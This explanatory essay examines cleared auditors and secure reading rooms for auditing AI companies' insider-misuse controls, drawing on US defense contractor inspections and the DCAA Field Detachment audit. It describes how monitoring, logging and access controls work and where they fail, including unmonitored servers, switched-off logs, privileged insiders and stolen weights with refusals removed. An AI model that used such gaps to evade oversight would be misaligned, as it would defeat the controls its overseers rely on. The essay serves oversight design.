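# Cleared auditors and secure reading rooms for checking AI companies' internal controls

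## The confidentiality objection and the arrangement proposed to meet it

Cleared auditors and secure reading rooms are two parts of one arrangement for inspecting secrets. A cleared auditor is an outside examiner who has been vetted, by a government or under an agreed private scheme, to see secret material. A secure reading room is a controlled place where outsiders can inspect that material but cannot freely copy or remove it. Governments, courts and arms inspectors have long worked this way, and some lawmakers and researchers now want similar rules for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

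An auditor might check an AI company's insider-misuse controls, the rules and technical limits meant to stop its own people from misusing its models. An engineer or chief executive with enough access could in principle run a powerful model in secret, remove its safeguards, or train it to favour their own interests. To guard against this, a company might require two people to approve any change to a model, or log every use in a record that no single employee can erase.

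Suppose a company announces that its internal controls prevent any single insider from secretly using or altering its models. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is true, because a published policy looks the same whether or not anyone follows it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely has the detail needed for real assurance, but also that companies are right to keep many of the details confidential. Evidence that would convince an auditor might also help a thief or a rival. The confidentiality objection is that an outside audit would itself expose the secrets the audited company must protect.

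### What a leak would do

The objection covers model weights, security architecture and trade secrets, and a leak of each does a different kind of damage.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run it outside the company's monitoring and train it further, for example to remove its refusals, and no one can recall the copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting what they could do with the files. The whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

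Security architecture is the design of a company's defences, including who can reach which systems, who approves access, and what the logs and monitors catch. Leaked details would help attackers find a way in faster, though they would not give them the model itself. Attackers can also exploit the access given to an outsider. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many firms had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, took large volumes of data, and searched it for further passwords and keys. If the concern is insider misuse, the person who would gain most from a leaked description of the monitoring may already work at the company. A company can reverse at least some of the damage by replacing its keys and redesigning its monitoring, at some cost.

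Trade secrets are the rest of what a competitor would pay for, such as training methods, data and the layout of the computing systems. A rival with enough of this information could build a similar model without stealing anyone's weights. US prosecutors have indicted a former Google employee for allegedly taking information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. A contractor for Anthropic carelessly left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's models.

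These examples show that the harms are real, but not that auditors cause them. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, caution that their examples are not specific to outside evaluation and that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. The Google case concerns an insider. The Meta case is the closest to harm caused by auditors, but the researchers there were given the files to keep, which a reading room rules out.

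### How the industry has put it

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models, but warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development and deployment". Euronews (2025) reported the statement, by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, on 30 July 2025.

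Trade associations made a fuller version of the objection in April 2026, when the European Commission consulted on how it would evaluate models under the EU's AI Act. The draft let the Commission ask for source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company's own employees have. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove all mention of outsiders' access to weights. BSA argued that a duty to open weights contradicts the rules of regulators elsewhere, who require developers to guard them closely, and invites similar demands from governments with weaker security. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was also concerned that an expert who evaluated several competing companies might unintentionally carry secrets between them. It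 wanted access to case files limited to those who need it, and binding security requirements for every expert.

Neither association rejected inspection outright. BSA preferred that evaluators query the model through a controlled interface, test it jointly with the developer, or work in a secure environment that leaves the weights in the developer's custody. The last option is close to a reading room. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, by contrast supported the broad powers. The final rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), still let the Commission request access to weights, source code and employee-level systems. They also require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation and bind the experts to confidentiality.

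The Great American AI Act, a draft US federal bill of 2026, would send government-licensed auditors into large AI developers. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that the bill's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". An AI safety group replied in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that not having such auditors was the greater risk.

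Confidentiality is not always the industry's main complaint. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring large AI developers to have a yearly outside audit, the first such requirement in the country according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. In testimony against the bill, NetChoice (2026) argued that there were no qualified auditors or recognised auditing standards, and did not mention trade secrets. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, said much the same of a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

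Companies also have a less respectable motive for secrecy. Cooley (2026), another law firm, warned AI developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A reading room doesn't address that fear, and it shouldn't, because the material at risk is a record of the company's failings, which audits are meant to find.

These statements all concern tests of models or audits of legal compliance, not insider-misuse controls in particular. The objection also applies to audits of those controls, but its strength differs because the auditor would ask for different things.

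### What the auditor would want to see

| Evidence | What it can show | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies on who may use, change or copy a model, and on emergency exceptions | The standard for judging everything else | Fairly little, unless they describe the defences in detail |
| Access settings: the accounts and permissions actually in force | Whether one person can both request and approve a change | Whom to bribe or hack, and where the gaps are |
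| Logs of model use, model changes and computing time | Whether practice matched policy, and who used the exceptions | What the monitoring misses, and which projects are under way |
| Interviews with staff, including junior engineers | How people get things done when the rules are slow | Depends on the questions |
| Live tests, in which a tester tries to do what the controls forbid | Whether a control stops anyone | If the test succeeds, a working method of attack |

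Most of the sensitive material here is security architecture. The auditor has little need to look at the weights, let alone copy them. A technician can check that the model in use is the one the company approved by computing a digital fingerprint of each on site and comparing the two. But if the model was tampered with before approval, the fingerprints would still match, and someone would have to examine the model itself.

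Brundage and colleagues include much of this evidence in their plan for general safety audits, along with incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. Audits at the lowest level take a few weeks, and the auditors accept most of what the company tells them and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Audits at the next level take months and cost perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors compare policy with practice in a sample of areas and can catch basic failures of security controls, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

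That assumption is awkward for insider misuse, because the person under suspicion might be the chief executive, and the people choosing which logs to hand over may report to him. Only the two higher levels, which involve authority to examine anything and continuous monitoring, are designed to detect deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was yet feasible.

Illinois law currently covers only some misuse of AI models by insiders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". From January 2028, an outside auditor must check compliance each year and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The wording on weights does not cover an insider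 who quietly uses a model without altering or copying it. A separate clause covers internal use, but only where it creates a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### How the arrangement works

The first step is to vet the auditors. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, among other things, before an agency decides. A facility clearance is a similar decision that a company site may hold or have access to classified information. An AI company's access logs are ordinarily commercial secrets, not classified information, so a government clearance does not by itself entitle an auditor to read them or make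 an auditor punishable for leaking them. It does show that someone has checked the auditor's background. Contracts have to cover access and penalties for leaks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions. The vetting body can also withhold approval, which matters if that body is the audited company or a government with a political interest in the result.

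A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but the need-to-know rule limits them to what their task requires. An auditor checking who can change a model, for example, needs the permission lists for the systems that store it, but not the recipe for training it. An audit team can also divide the work so that no member sees the whole design. However, each member then sees less of how the parts fit together, and may miss a way around the controls that involves several parts.

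Reading rooms guard against accidental leaks that vetting cannot prevent, such as when an honest auditor loses a laptop. In Illinois, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying, keeping or removing material. The European Commission adopted a similar arrangement for its own case files. When it proposes to fine an AI company, outside lawyers and experts whom the company has named in advance may read other parties' secrets in the file, if necessary only at the Commission's offices, but may not share them with the company.

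Such limits protect documents well but do almost nothing to stop an auditor from remembering what she read. The room therefore best protects model weights, which number in the billions and can't be memorized, but an auditor of insider controls needs these least. It is weaker at protecting the security architecture, which she needs most, because she can easily remember a detail such as which server nobody monitors. Tight limits on notes also make it harder for her to compare logs from different days or to prove later what she saw.

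Someone also has to monitor how the reading room is used. The draft European rules allowed the Commission to make a company stop logging the evaluators' access, so that the company could not follow the test. BSA replied that the company could not then verify that the evaluators had used their access only for its stated purpose, and proposed a logging method that both sides would agree on. The Commission kept the power, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict more sharply in an audit of insider controls, because the logs are part of what the auditor has come to check. Switching them off would create, for a few days, the kind of monitoring gap the auditor is concerned about.

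Finally, a small number of readers get a full report, including the evidence and the weaknesses, and the public gets a short conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. In Illinois the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The developer chooses the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted. This may be tolerable for a general compliance audit, but when an audit examines whether executives can misuse a model, the people it might implicate read the full report and decide what others may read.

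In six of the seven cases that follow, some version of these rules gave outsiders access to material that its owner wanted kept secret. The public record of these cases lets readers judge what the outsiders saw, what they missed and what leaked. The seventh case, the clearance suspensions of 2025, concerns a government's power to decide who may be an inspector.

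## US inspections of defense contractors that hold classified information

Thousands of American companies handle classified information, on their own premises or someone else's, and government inspectors check how well they protect it. A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program to replace various agencies' separate schemes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, inspects contractors for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and covers an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts. Much of what the public knows about the results comes from *Industrial Security*, an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

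The confidentiality objection is weaker here than at an AI company because most of the secrets belong to the government that sends the inspectors. But the inspectors also see the company's own information, including its building and computer security, staff files, and record of mistakes.

### What a company agrees to

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it, and DCSA has to find that its access would meet a legitimate government need. The company must sign a security agreement and take part in continuing inspections to keep the clearance. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, which is online as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

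So an AI company couldn't volunteer for this program to reassure people about its insider controls. It would first need classified work, and inspectors would then check how it protected the classified information, which might have little to do with how its staff use its models.

The most senior manager at the site is accountable for security and can't delegate that accountability. This manager appoints a facility security officer to supervise the protective measures and an official to run an insider threat program. One employee may hold both posts. Anyone else with the power to influence classified work, such as a majority owner, must either get a security clearance or be formally excluded from classified information by a board resolution.

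eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the company to inspect itself formally at least once a year, write up what it finds, and keep the report for DCSA to read at the next government review. Each year, the senior manager certifies to DCSA that the self-inspection took place and that the company has corrected the problems. Before putting classified information on a computer system, the company must also certify the system's protections and wait for a government official to authorise the system.

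### The inspection

Pentagon guidance calls for a government review every 12 months at sites that hold classified material or are under foreign ownership or influence, and every 18 months at the rest. DCSA can hold a review earlier or later depending on risk.

An industrial security representative conducts the review, joined by an information systems specialist if the site has classified computer systems. One representative can finish a small site with no classified material in a day, while a large site takes longer and needs a bigger team. DCSA usually gives notice, though the rule also allows unannounced visits. The inspectors may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company must arrange private interviews with employees during working hours and hand over relevant personnel, security and insider-threat records on request.

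DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* describes what the inspectors do with this access. They compare the company's internal procedures with the rule, discuss how an adversary might target the site, and judge whether the company's measures would counter the attempt. They also check that the company has fixed problems found in the previous review and advise it on how to improve. DCSA calls the process "a collaborative effort".

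After an inspection, DCSA rates the site superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The rating depends first on compliance with the rule, and also on management support, staff awareness and the company's part in the wider security community. Any site in "general conformity" gets at least a satisfactory rating, which means that inspectors found no critical vulnerability, systemic vulnerability or serious security issue. A site can therefore have several lesser weaknesses and still pass.

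The company must then address the findings. If the site was rated satisfactory or better, the company and DCSA correspond about what the company has fixed, within 15 days for any vulnerabilities and 30 days for administrative findings. If the site was rated marginal or unsatisfactory, DCSA examines the company's written response and does another compliance review, within 120 days for a marginal rating and 30 days for an unsatisfactory one.

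DCSA can also invalidate the facility clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified contracts or material while it fixes the problems. If the company will not or cannot fix them, DCSA can revoke the clearance. GAO does not report how often either happens. Those numbers would help, because a bad rating matters much more if it sometimes makes a company lose contracts.

### What stays private

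DCSA learns about a company's failings from the company's own reports as well as from inspections. eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires companies to report signs of an insider threat, suspicious approaches to staff, and adverse information about anyone with a clearance. If classified information may have leaked, the company must start an inquiry immediately and tell DCSA promptly if it confirms the loss or still suspects one. The final report names the people responsible and describes any disciplinary action. The company must report suspected spying to the FBI as well as to DCSA.

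The government's access has at least one limit that protects the company's business. After a cyberattack on a defense contractor, Pentagon staff can ask to examine its equipment, but the company only has to give them the access they need to determine whether Pentagon information was stolen and, if so, what it was. An AI company might accept a similar limit, with auditors examining only what they need to establish whether someone has used a model outside the rules.

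Little of this information becomes public. The company keeps its self-inspection report for DCSA to read, and the findings pass between the company and the agency. If a subcontractor gets a marginal or unsatisfactory rating, DCSA tells the main contractor. Even the military departments, whose classified information contractors often hold, told GAO that they have trouble finding out whether a given site complies. DCSA briefs industry on common failings but produces no annual report on trends, and the published figures are totals that don't identify companies. A contractor is not allowed to use its clearance in advertising.

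If AI companies had the same arrangement, the public would learn roughly how many had passed, but not which ones. A total gives a rough picture of an industry with thousands of contractors, but it would be nearly useless for five or six leading AI companies, and people would soon guess which ones had passed.

The inspections also produce sensitive findings that need protection. DCSA keeps them in a central database, and every two weeks its headquarters sends out a spreadsheet from it with separate tabs for active facilities, security violations and open vulnerabilities across the country. The spreadsheet helps inspectors, but it would also help a spy. An AI company could reasonably object to having the weak points of its monitoring listed in a file like that. Vetting the inspectors and making them work on site would not address this objection, because the findings would still leave the site.

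GAO does not describe any leak by an inspector, but this is only mildly reassuring because GAO was not looking for one. The violations it counts are failures by contractors.

### How much inspecting gets done

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. The table gives GAO's figures for this work and its cost. DCSA attributes the low numbers of reviews in 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic, when it monitored many sites remotely instead.

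| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Industrial security staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 400 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 412 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 394 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 403 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 479 | $163.2 million |

The growth in staff makes the program look stronger than it is. More than half of the 76 people added in 2025 went to headquarters, partly to vet companies for foreign ownership. The number in the field rose only from 319 to 329 over the four years. Some of the extra money paid for a new computer system.

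Even if every dollar in 2025 had gone to reviews, each would have cost about $35,000. The second-lowest level of AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost perhaps $1 million or more. The comparison is rough, since many of DCSA's sites are small offices, but it suggests that routine reviews are often shallow.

DCSA also falls well short of its own schedule. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 sites were due for a review and DCSA reviewed 3,618 of them. GAO says DCSA conducts under 40% of required inspections. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

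In June 2023 DCSA asked its superiors at the Pentagon for help, saying it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared companies. Its preferred option would have added 230 industrial security representatives and 164 information systems specialists. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of the options, and officials there said the request lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. In August 2026 the Pentagon sent GAO a plan for dealing with the shortage by September 2027. It has moved some staff into inspection work and intends to revise the timetable for reviews. If the new timetable allows longer gaps between reviews, DCSA could meet its target without inspecting companies more often.

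### What the inspectors found

GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. A violation is a breach of the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Most of the 815 involved data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. By September 2025, the companies and DCSA had closed 576 of the violations, in an average of 67 days. The others had been open for an average of 101 days.

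Most reports of violations came from the contractors, so the program relies heavily on self-reporting. This probably works for data spills, because they are mostly accidents and hiding one would be riskier than reporting it. It would work much less well if an executive were secretly misusing a model and could decide what the company reported.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Inspectors identify them during reviews, and 1,032 were open in September 2025. Companies seem to fix most of them fairly fast, since 78% had been open for 90 days or less. But 225 had been open for longer, 20 of them for at least 300 days and one for more than 1,000.

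Computer security made up only 11% of these weaknesses. Faulty procedures accounted for 22%, gaps in security training and briefings for 20%, and decisions about who may see classified information, including whether they have a need to know it, for 16%. These percentages don't reflect how dangerous each weakness was, so a missed training session counts the same as an unmonitored server.

### Why so few companies fail

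According to DCSA, 99% of the facilities in the program are in general conformity, so only about 1% could be rated marginal or unsatisfactory. This could mean that nearly all of the contractors are sound or that inspectors seldom fail anyone.

Contractors have reason to be careful, because they can lose their classified work if they are not, and they employ people to prevent that. Many sites also have little to get wrong. In 2023, about two-thirds were on the 18-month schedule, which is for sites that hold no classified material and are free of foreign influence. DCSA scores each site on 17 risk indicators to decide which to review first, and it tends to choose those working on critical technologies.

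Each year, a senior manager at each contractor certifies the company's self-inspections to the government. In spring 2025, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff. In six of the groups, participants said that poor self-inspections usually point to security problems. Some described self-inspections that companies had "pencil whipped", meaning they had ticked the boxes without doing the work.

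Participants in eight groups said that visiting a site in person was critical to finding failings, and one said that 90% of deviations were found that way. Another said that when inspectors returned after the pandemic, they found many tasks that companies had left undone, including software updates.

All 12 groups complained about the office that remotely oversees around 5,000 lower-risk sites. In June 2025 the office had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors. One participant said every site they had looked at from the office's list was "a mess". Yet DCSA planned to increase remote reviews from 100 in fiscal 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal 2026. So a fair number of fiscal 2026 ratings may come from remote reviews, which inspectors say miss things.

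The focus groups are weaker evidence than a survey of contractors would be. GAO listed a theme if at least one person raised it in at least half of the groups, so a theme from six groups could come from only six people. The participants also had an interest in saying that the program needs more inspectors, as all 12 groups did. Still, they had seen the sites and had little reason to invent stories about bad self-inspections.

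The meaning of a pass explains much of the conflict. A company with a careless self-inspection and a token insider-threat program can still be rated satisfactory if the inspectors don't consider the failings critical, systemic or serious. Inspectors usually announce the visit, which gives the company time to prepare. They are there partly to help it improve, and a marginal rating may seem unhelpful when the company has promised to fix its problems within a month. The Pentagon also has an incentive to pass contractors, because it is often their customer and losing one would delay its own projects, though GAO reports no pressure on inspectors to pass anyone.

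A better test would send a second team, without notice, to a random sample of sites that had just passed. GAO instead interviewed officials, ran the focus groups and analysed DCSA's own data. On this evidence, most contractors probably have no glaring failure that a short visit would reveal, but the ratings are probably weak evidence of whether their controls would stop a determined insider. A similar pass for an AI company would be useful, but it would not establish whether its chief executive could secretly use a model.

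### Checks on insiders

The program also covers insiders, and some of its requirements closely resemble the controls an AI company would need. The requirement for contractors to run insider-threat programs followed the mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. According to DCSA's *Insider Threat*, the agency began checking in December 2016 that companies met the minimum requirements. A company must appoint a senior official for its insider-threat program, train its cleared staff, put controls on its classified systems, and be able to gather relevant information from across the site. It also needs procedures for spotting and reporting warning signs.

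eCFR sets out the technical side. Companies must have procedures for monitoring what users do on classified networks, by hand or automatically, and must protect the resulting logs and restrict access to them to privileged users. Users may not share passwords, and have to accept that the company can use the monitoring as evidence against them. The company also needs a change control process, which keeps track of alterations to a system and identifies any that might require the government to authorise it again.

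An auditor of insider-misuse controls would ask for much the same evidence, and outside inspectors already review this kind of evidence at thousands of sites. This is evidence that outsiders can examine a company's internal monitoring without wrecking it, although these inspectors work for the government and most of the sites are far less attractive to thieves than a leading AI company.

Documenting controls is easier than making them work. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups said that many insider-threat programs were ineffective. One had seen "a lot of programs" with documentation but no plan for carrying it out. Another asked a company of five people about its program and was told, "we look at each other and that's it". That may be reasonable for five people in one room, but it would be badly inadequate at an AI company with thousands of employees and automated systems that can run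 a model overnight.

The program also focuses mainly on preventing leaks of secrets. Unless a contract requires more, the rule sets the baseline for a classified system at moderate for confidentiality but low for integrity (protection against unauthorised alteration). An AI company would have to worry about both leaks and unauthorised changes. An engineer could secretly train a model to favour his own interests without ever taking a file out of the building, and a system designed mainly to catch leaks could miss him. The change control process might catch him, but only if the company treated changes to the model as relevant to security.

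The rule also does not require inspectors to try to defeat the controls. The company's systems manager certifies that the controls are in place and properly tested. Inspectors can question that certification, and the information systems specialists are trained to do so, but a company that wanted to hide a gap would have the advantage of knowing where it was.

Senior people are the hardest to guard against. The site's top manager appoints the insider-threat official, who must then watch for threats that could come from that manager. Restricting the logs to privileged users keeps most staff from tampering with them, but someone who meant to misuse an AI model might well be a privileged user. A more promising rule requires powerful owners and executives to either be vetted or accept exclusion from classified information. An AI company's board could likewise bar its chief executive from direct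 access to the most capable models, and an auditor could check the permission lists to see whether the ban was in force.

Contractors' employees can also report security problems without going through their managers, either in the private interviews with inspectors or through hotlines run by federal agencies. An AI auditor would probably need both, since a junior engineer may be the only person outside the executive's circle who knows that someone has switched off the logging.

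## Audits of contractors on secret intelligence programs

Both security inspectors and outside auditors visit companies doing secret work. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks the bills for Pentagon contracts, and until 2025 it had a separate unit, the Field Detachment, for the most secret ones. The Detachment audited companies that worked for the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, and on special access programs. A special access program is a classified program with its own list of admitted people and stricter rules than ordinary secrecy levels require.

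The Detachment's auditors checked whether a company had spent the money it charged to the government and whether its engineers had worked the hours it billed. They did not test security controls, such as who could copy a file or switch off a log, so a clean audit was no evidence that the company could stop a dishonest insider. But the auditors did have to enter secret programs and handle secret papers, and AI companies object to giving auditors this kind of access.

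In 2017 the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General audited the auditors who check contractors on secret programs. It later released its report, *Audit of the Defense Contract Audit Agency Field Detachment* (2017), under the Freedom of Information Act, with many passages blacked out. The findings support the companies' case more than anything known about the security inspections does, because the people cleared to see the secrets were careless with them.

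### How the auditors got in

The unit began in 1958 as part of the Air Force's audit agency, supporting contracts for airborne reconnaissance. It expanded in 1960 with the creation of the National Reconnaissance Office and moved to DCAA in 1968, according to DoD OIG (2017). By November 2015 it had about 450 people, in a regional office in Virginia and a network of field offices. The number of contractor sites they covered is still secret. At some of these sites, the auditors worked in rooms that the National Reconnaissance Office had accredited for handling intelligence secrets.

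Most of the auditors' work would have been familiar to any accountant. They examined bills, price estimates for new contracts, and each year's costs. Every year they also had to check labour charges, partly by interviewing employees, and confirm that materials the company had bought existed and had gone into the contract work.

DCAA's audit manual describes the auditor's role as mainly advisory. The auditor gives an opinion on the costs to the contracting officer, who manages the contract, and the public does not normally see the opinion. The manual instructs staff to mark a contractor's financial information as proprietary even when they pass it to GAO, and it cites the federal law against disclosing such information.

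The need-to-know rule applied to each special access program separately, and an auditor's access had to contribute "clearly and materially" to overseeing the program. The Detachment had to request access for each person and each program, and to coordinate with the officials in charge of the program's security. Some programs allowed only a few people to have access. When an auditor no longer needed access, a security officer had to debrief her to end it formally.

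Such strict admission would address one of the AI companies' concerns fairly well, because an auditor admitted to one company's access logs would have no right to see a rival's. But it requires someone to keep lists of who is admitted, which the Detachment did not do.

### What the inspectors found

The Pentagon's central office for special access programs asked for the audit. The inspector general's team worked on it from September 2015 to March 2017. They visited the regional office and several field offices and looked through safes, registers and training records.

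In some branch offices, auditors had put papers from different special access programs in the same safe drawers. Programs may share a facility if the security offices responsible for them sign an agreement, but these branch offices had no such agreements. The mixing of papers makes CCIA Europe's worry that an expert might carry secrets from one AI company to another seem less far-fetched. Some of the branch offices were approved for intelligence material but not for special access material, so the auditors should not have been working on those programs there. The server rooms had no list of who could enter and no visitor log.

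The Detachment's leaders kept no reliable list of who had access to special access programs, and nobody knew how many of its people did. In November 2015 the leaders set up an internal team to make a list, but the team relied on interviews and on a database that left out programs outside the Defense Department. It did not involve the officials who controlled access, who could have corrected the list. The team found former employees who had never been debriefed, though their number is redacted. The inspectors found other people who still had access to programs they were not working on. Staff at one branch had been arranging access directly with the programs' security officers, without telling the Detachment's management or its security staff.

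Document control was no better. The rules require a separate register for special access documents, with a full count every year. The Detachment kept a single register for these and its other top secret papers, and inspectors found unlisted classified documents in the safes. Some entries gave vague titles or the wrong page count. Because of these errors, the register might not have shown that a document was missing.

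The auditors' own documents also posed a risk, because several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The inspectors said that the programs' security officers should check for this, but the Detachment's supervisors were doing it themselves, sometimes without the official guide to what was secret. DCAA replied that its auditors were only reusing information that others had already classified, and that supervisors checked it against the originals. The inspectors had the better argument, since a check against each original can miss what the combination reveals. An AI auditor would face the same problem when writing a public summary, because two minor gaps in a company's monitoring might together show an attacker how to get in.

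The inspectors sampled staff training records and found that no one in the sample had completed the annual course on protecting special access programs. The sample was not random and its size is secret, but it probably gives a fair picture. The Detachment's head of security said there had been no such course for at least two years, because DCAA had replaced it with general training on information security.

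Many of these problems were already known. The special access office had inspected the Detachment in May 2012, raised seven areas of concern and listed 27 security incidents that were still open. It then supplied more than four person-years of security help. Similar problems, including poor filing, remained when the inspector general's team arrived three years later. The head of security said she had not realised that the 2012 visit was a formal compliance inspection, and the regional director did not know about the 27 incidents.

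### Whether any secret got out

The public text describes no case in which the inspectors confirmed that a secret had reached someone not entitled to it, but most of a passage headed "Inappropriate Access and Storage" is blacked out. In October 2016 DCAA told the field offices to correct inappropriate access to classified material, and the inspectors recommended limiting access to people approved for the programs. So some staff could probably reach papers from programs they were not approved for, though it is unknown whether any of them read the papers.

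The inspectors also drew a conclusion about what the failings had led to, but it too is blacked out. DCAA's director, Anita Bales, replied that the inspectors had given no evidence for it. The inspectors answered that their examples supported it, and cited a definition in the Pentagon's security manual. That definition is also blacked out, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The two sides may have disagreed partly about the meaning of a word.

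The Detachment's own records might have settled the question, but it had lost detailed records of incidents before January 2015 along with the classified network that stored its incident data. The National Reconnaissance Office shut down that network in August 2014. The network was approved only for that office's intelligence material, and the Detachment had also been using it for special access programs and other customers' information.

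For the next year or so, the Detachment kept an informal log on a shared drive. It did not restrict access to the log to security staff, and many entries were incomplete. One recorded that people had taken unauthorised electronic devices into a secure room, but not when, or how anyone had responded. The Detachment's policy also did not require it to report actual or possible compromises to the special access office, so the office might not have learned of them even if the log had been kept properly.

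That office agreed to assess the risk from the missing records and to produce a preliminary report within 90 days, as long as DCAA helped. The result doesn't seem to be public, and the assessors may have had little information to work with.

So the Detachment's history does not prove that cleared auditors leak, but it is poor evidence that they don't. An AI company would be entitled to ask any prospective auditor for its incident records, and to refuse one that kept no such records. It would also be reasonable for a different body to inspect the auditor's offices, since the Detachment's serious failings came to light only when outsiders looked.

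### Programs that nobody audited

The inspector general's other main finding was that DCAA's leaders gave priority to audits outside the special access programs. At the end of fiscal 2011, DCAA had a backlog of more than 20,000 audits of contractors' past costs, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025). DCAA's planning guidance for fiscal 2015 and 2016 made these audits the top priority and did not mention the Detachment's secret work.

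The inspectors met cleared auditors who were doing only unclassified work, and some had not had a classified assignment in more than three years. Staff could work from home, where they couldn't handle classified material, one to four days a week. Some secure rooms were mostly empty while cleared staff sat in ordinary offices, and people went in only to log on to keep their accounts active.

The loss of the network made secret audits even harder. By May 2017 the Detachment had no replacement, so its auditors had to print classified material and find somewhere to store it. Supervisors withdrew requests for classified assignments. The inspectors also believed that some auditors were writing their working papers on a contractor's computers. DCAA denied this, saying its access was read-only. The same dispute could arise in an AI company's reading room. If an auditor has to type her suspicions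 on the company's computer, the company may be able to read them before she has finished.

A bigger obstacle was that the Detachment did not know about all the programs it was responsible for auditing. It usually learned of a secret contract when the government office that had placed it asked for an audit or sent a payment voucher for approval. Staff knew that some of these offices had not been forthcoming, and one branch knew of a large special access contract that was missing from the annual plan. The regional director told the inspectors she couldn't guarantee that the Detachment had identified every secret contract. She and her managers lacked the access they needed to find out.

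Auditors discovered some of the missing programs through their yearly labour checks, because a company has to charge its engineers' hours to something even when a program is secret. Audits of insider misuse could use a similar check. An executive who was secretly using a model would be unlikely to declare the project to auditors, but it would still need computing time and probably somebody's working hours. An auditor who compared the total computing time with the time used by declared projects might find unexplained use, though only if she could trust the total.

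Strict limits on access also left some auditors without supervision. In several offices, only one person had access to a given program, and neither her supervisor nor the branch manager could see her work. DCAA said that in such cases another supervisor with access oversaw the work, or DCAA withdrew from the audit, but the inspectors had found at least one case in which no supervisor had access. An AI company that admitted a single auditor to its security architecture would reduce the chance of a leak, but nobody could catch her mistakes or notice if she had become too friendly with the company.

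### DCAA's response

The inspector general made 41 recommendations, and DCAA accepted most of them. DCAA had already moved all security work under one agency-wide officer in January 2016, and it reassigned the Detachment's regional director that November, while the audit was still under way. The table lists the main fixes DCAA reported or promised.

| Problem | DCAA's fix | Date given |
|---|---|---|
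| Poor records of security incidents | A new reporting procedure, and a database open only to security staff | January 2016 |
| No formal way to request program access | A standard form and process | February 2017 |
| People with access they no longer needed | Debriefings and removal from the access database | September 2017 |
| No annual training on special access programs | New initial and refresher courses | December 2017 |
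| Unreliable lists of people and documents | An automated system for both | January 2018 |
| Outdated security policies | New policies and procedures | March 2018 |

When the report came out, three recommendations were closed, and the agencies had acceptable plans for another 27. The inspectors considered the responses to the other 11 inadequate. Those 11 included recommendations on replacing the classified network and getting the offices approved for special access work. Whether DCAA met its deadlines does not seem to be public.

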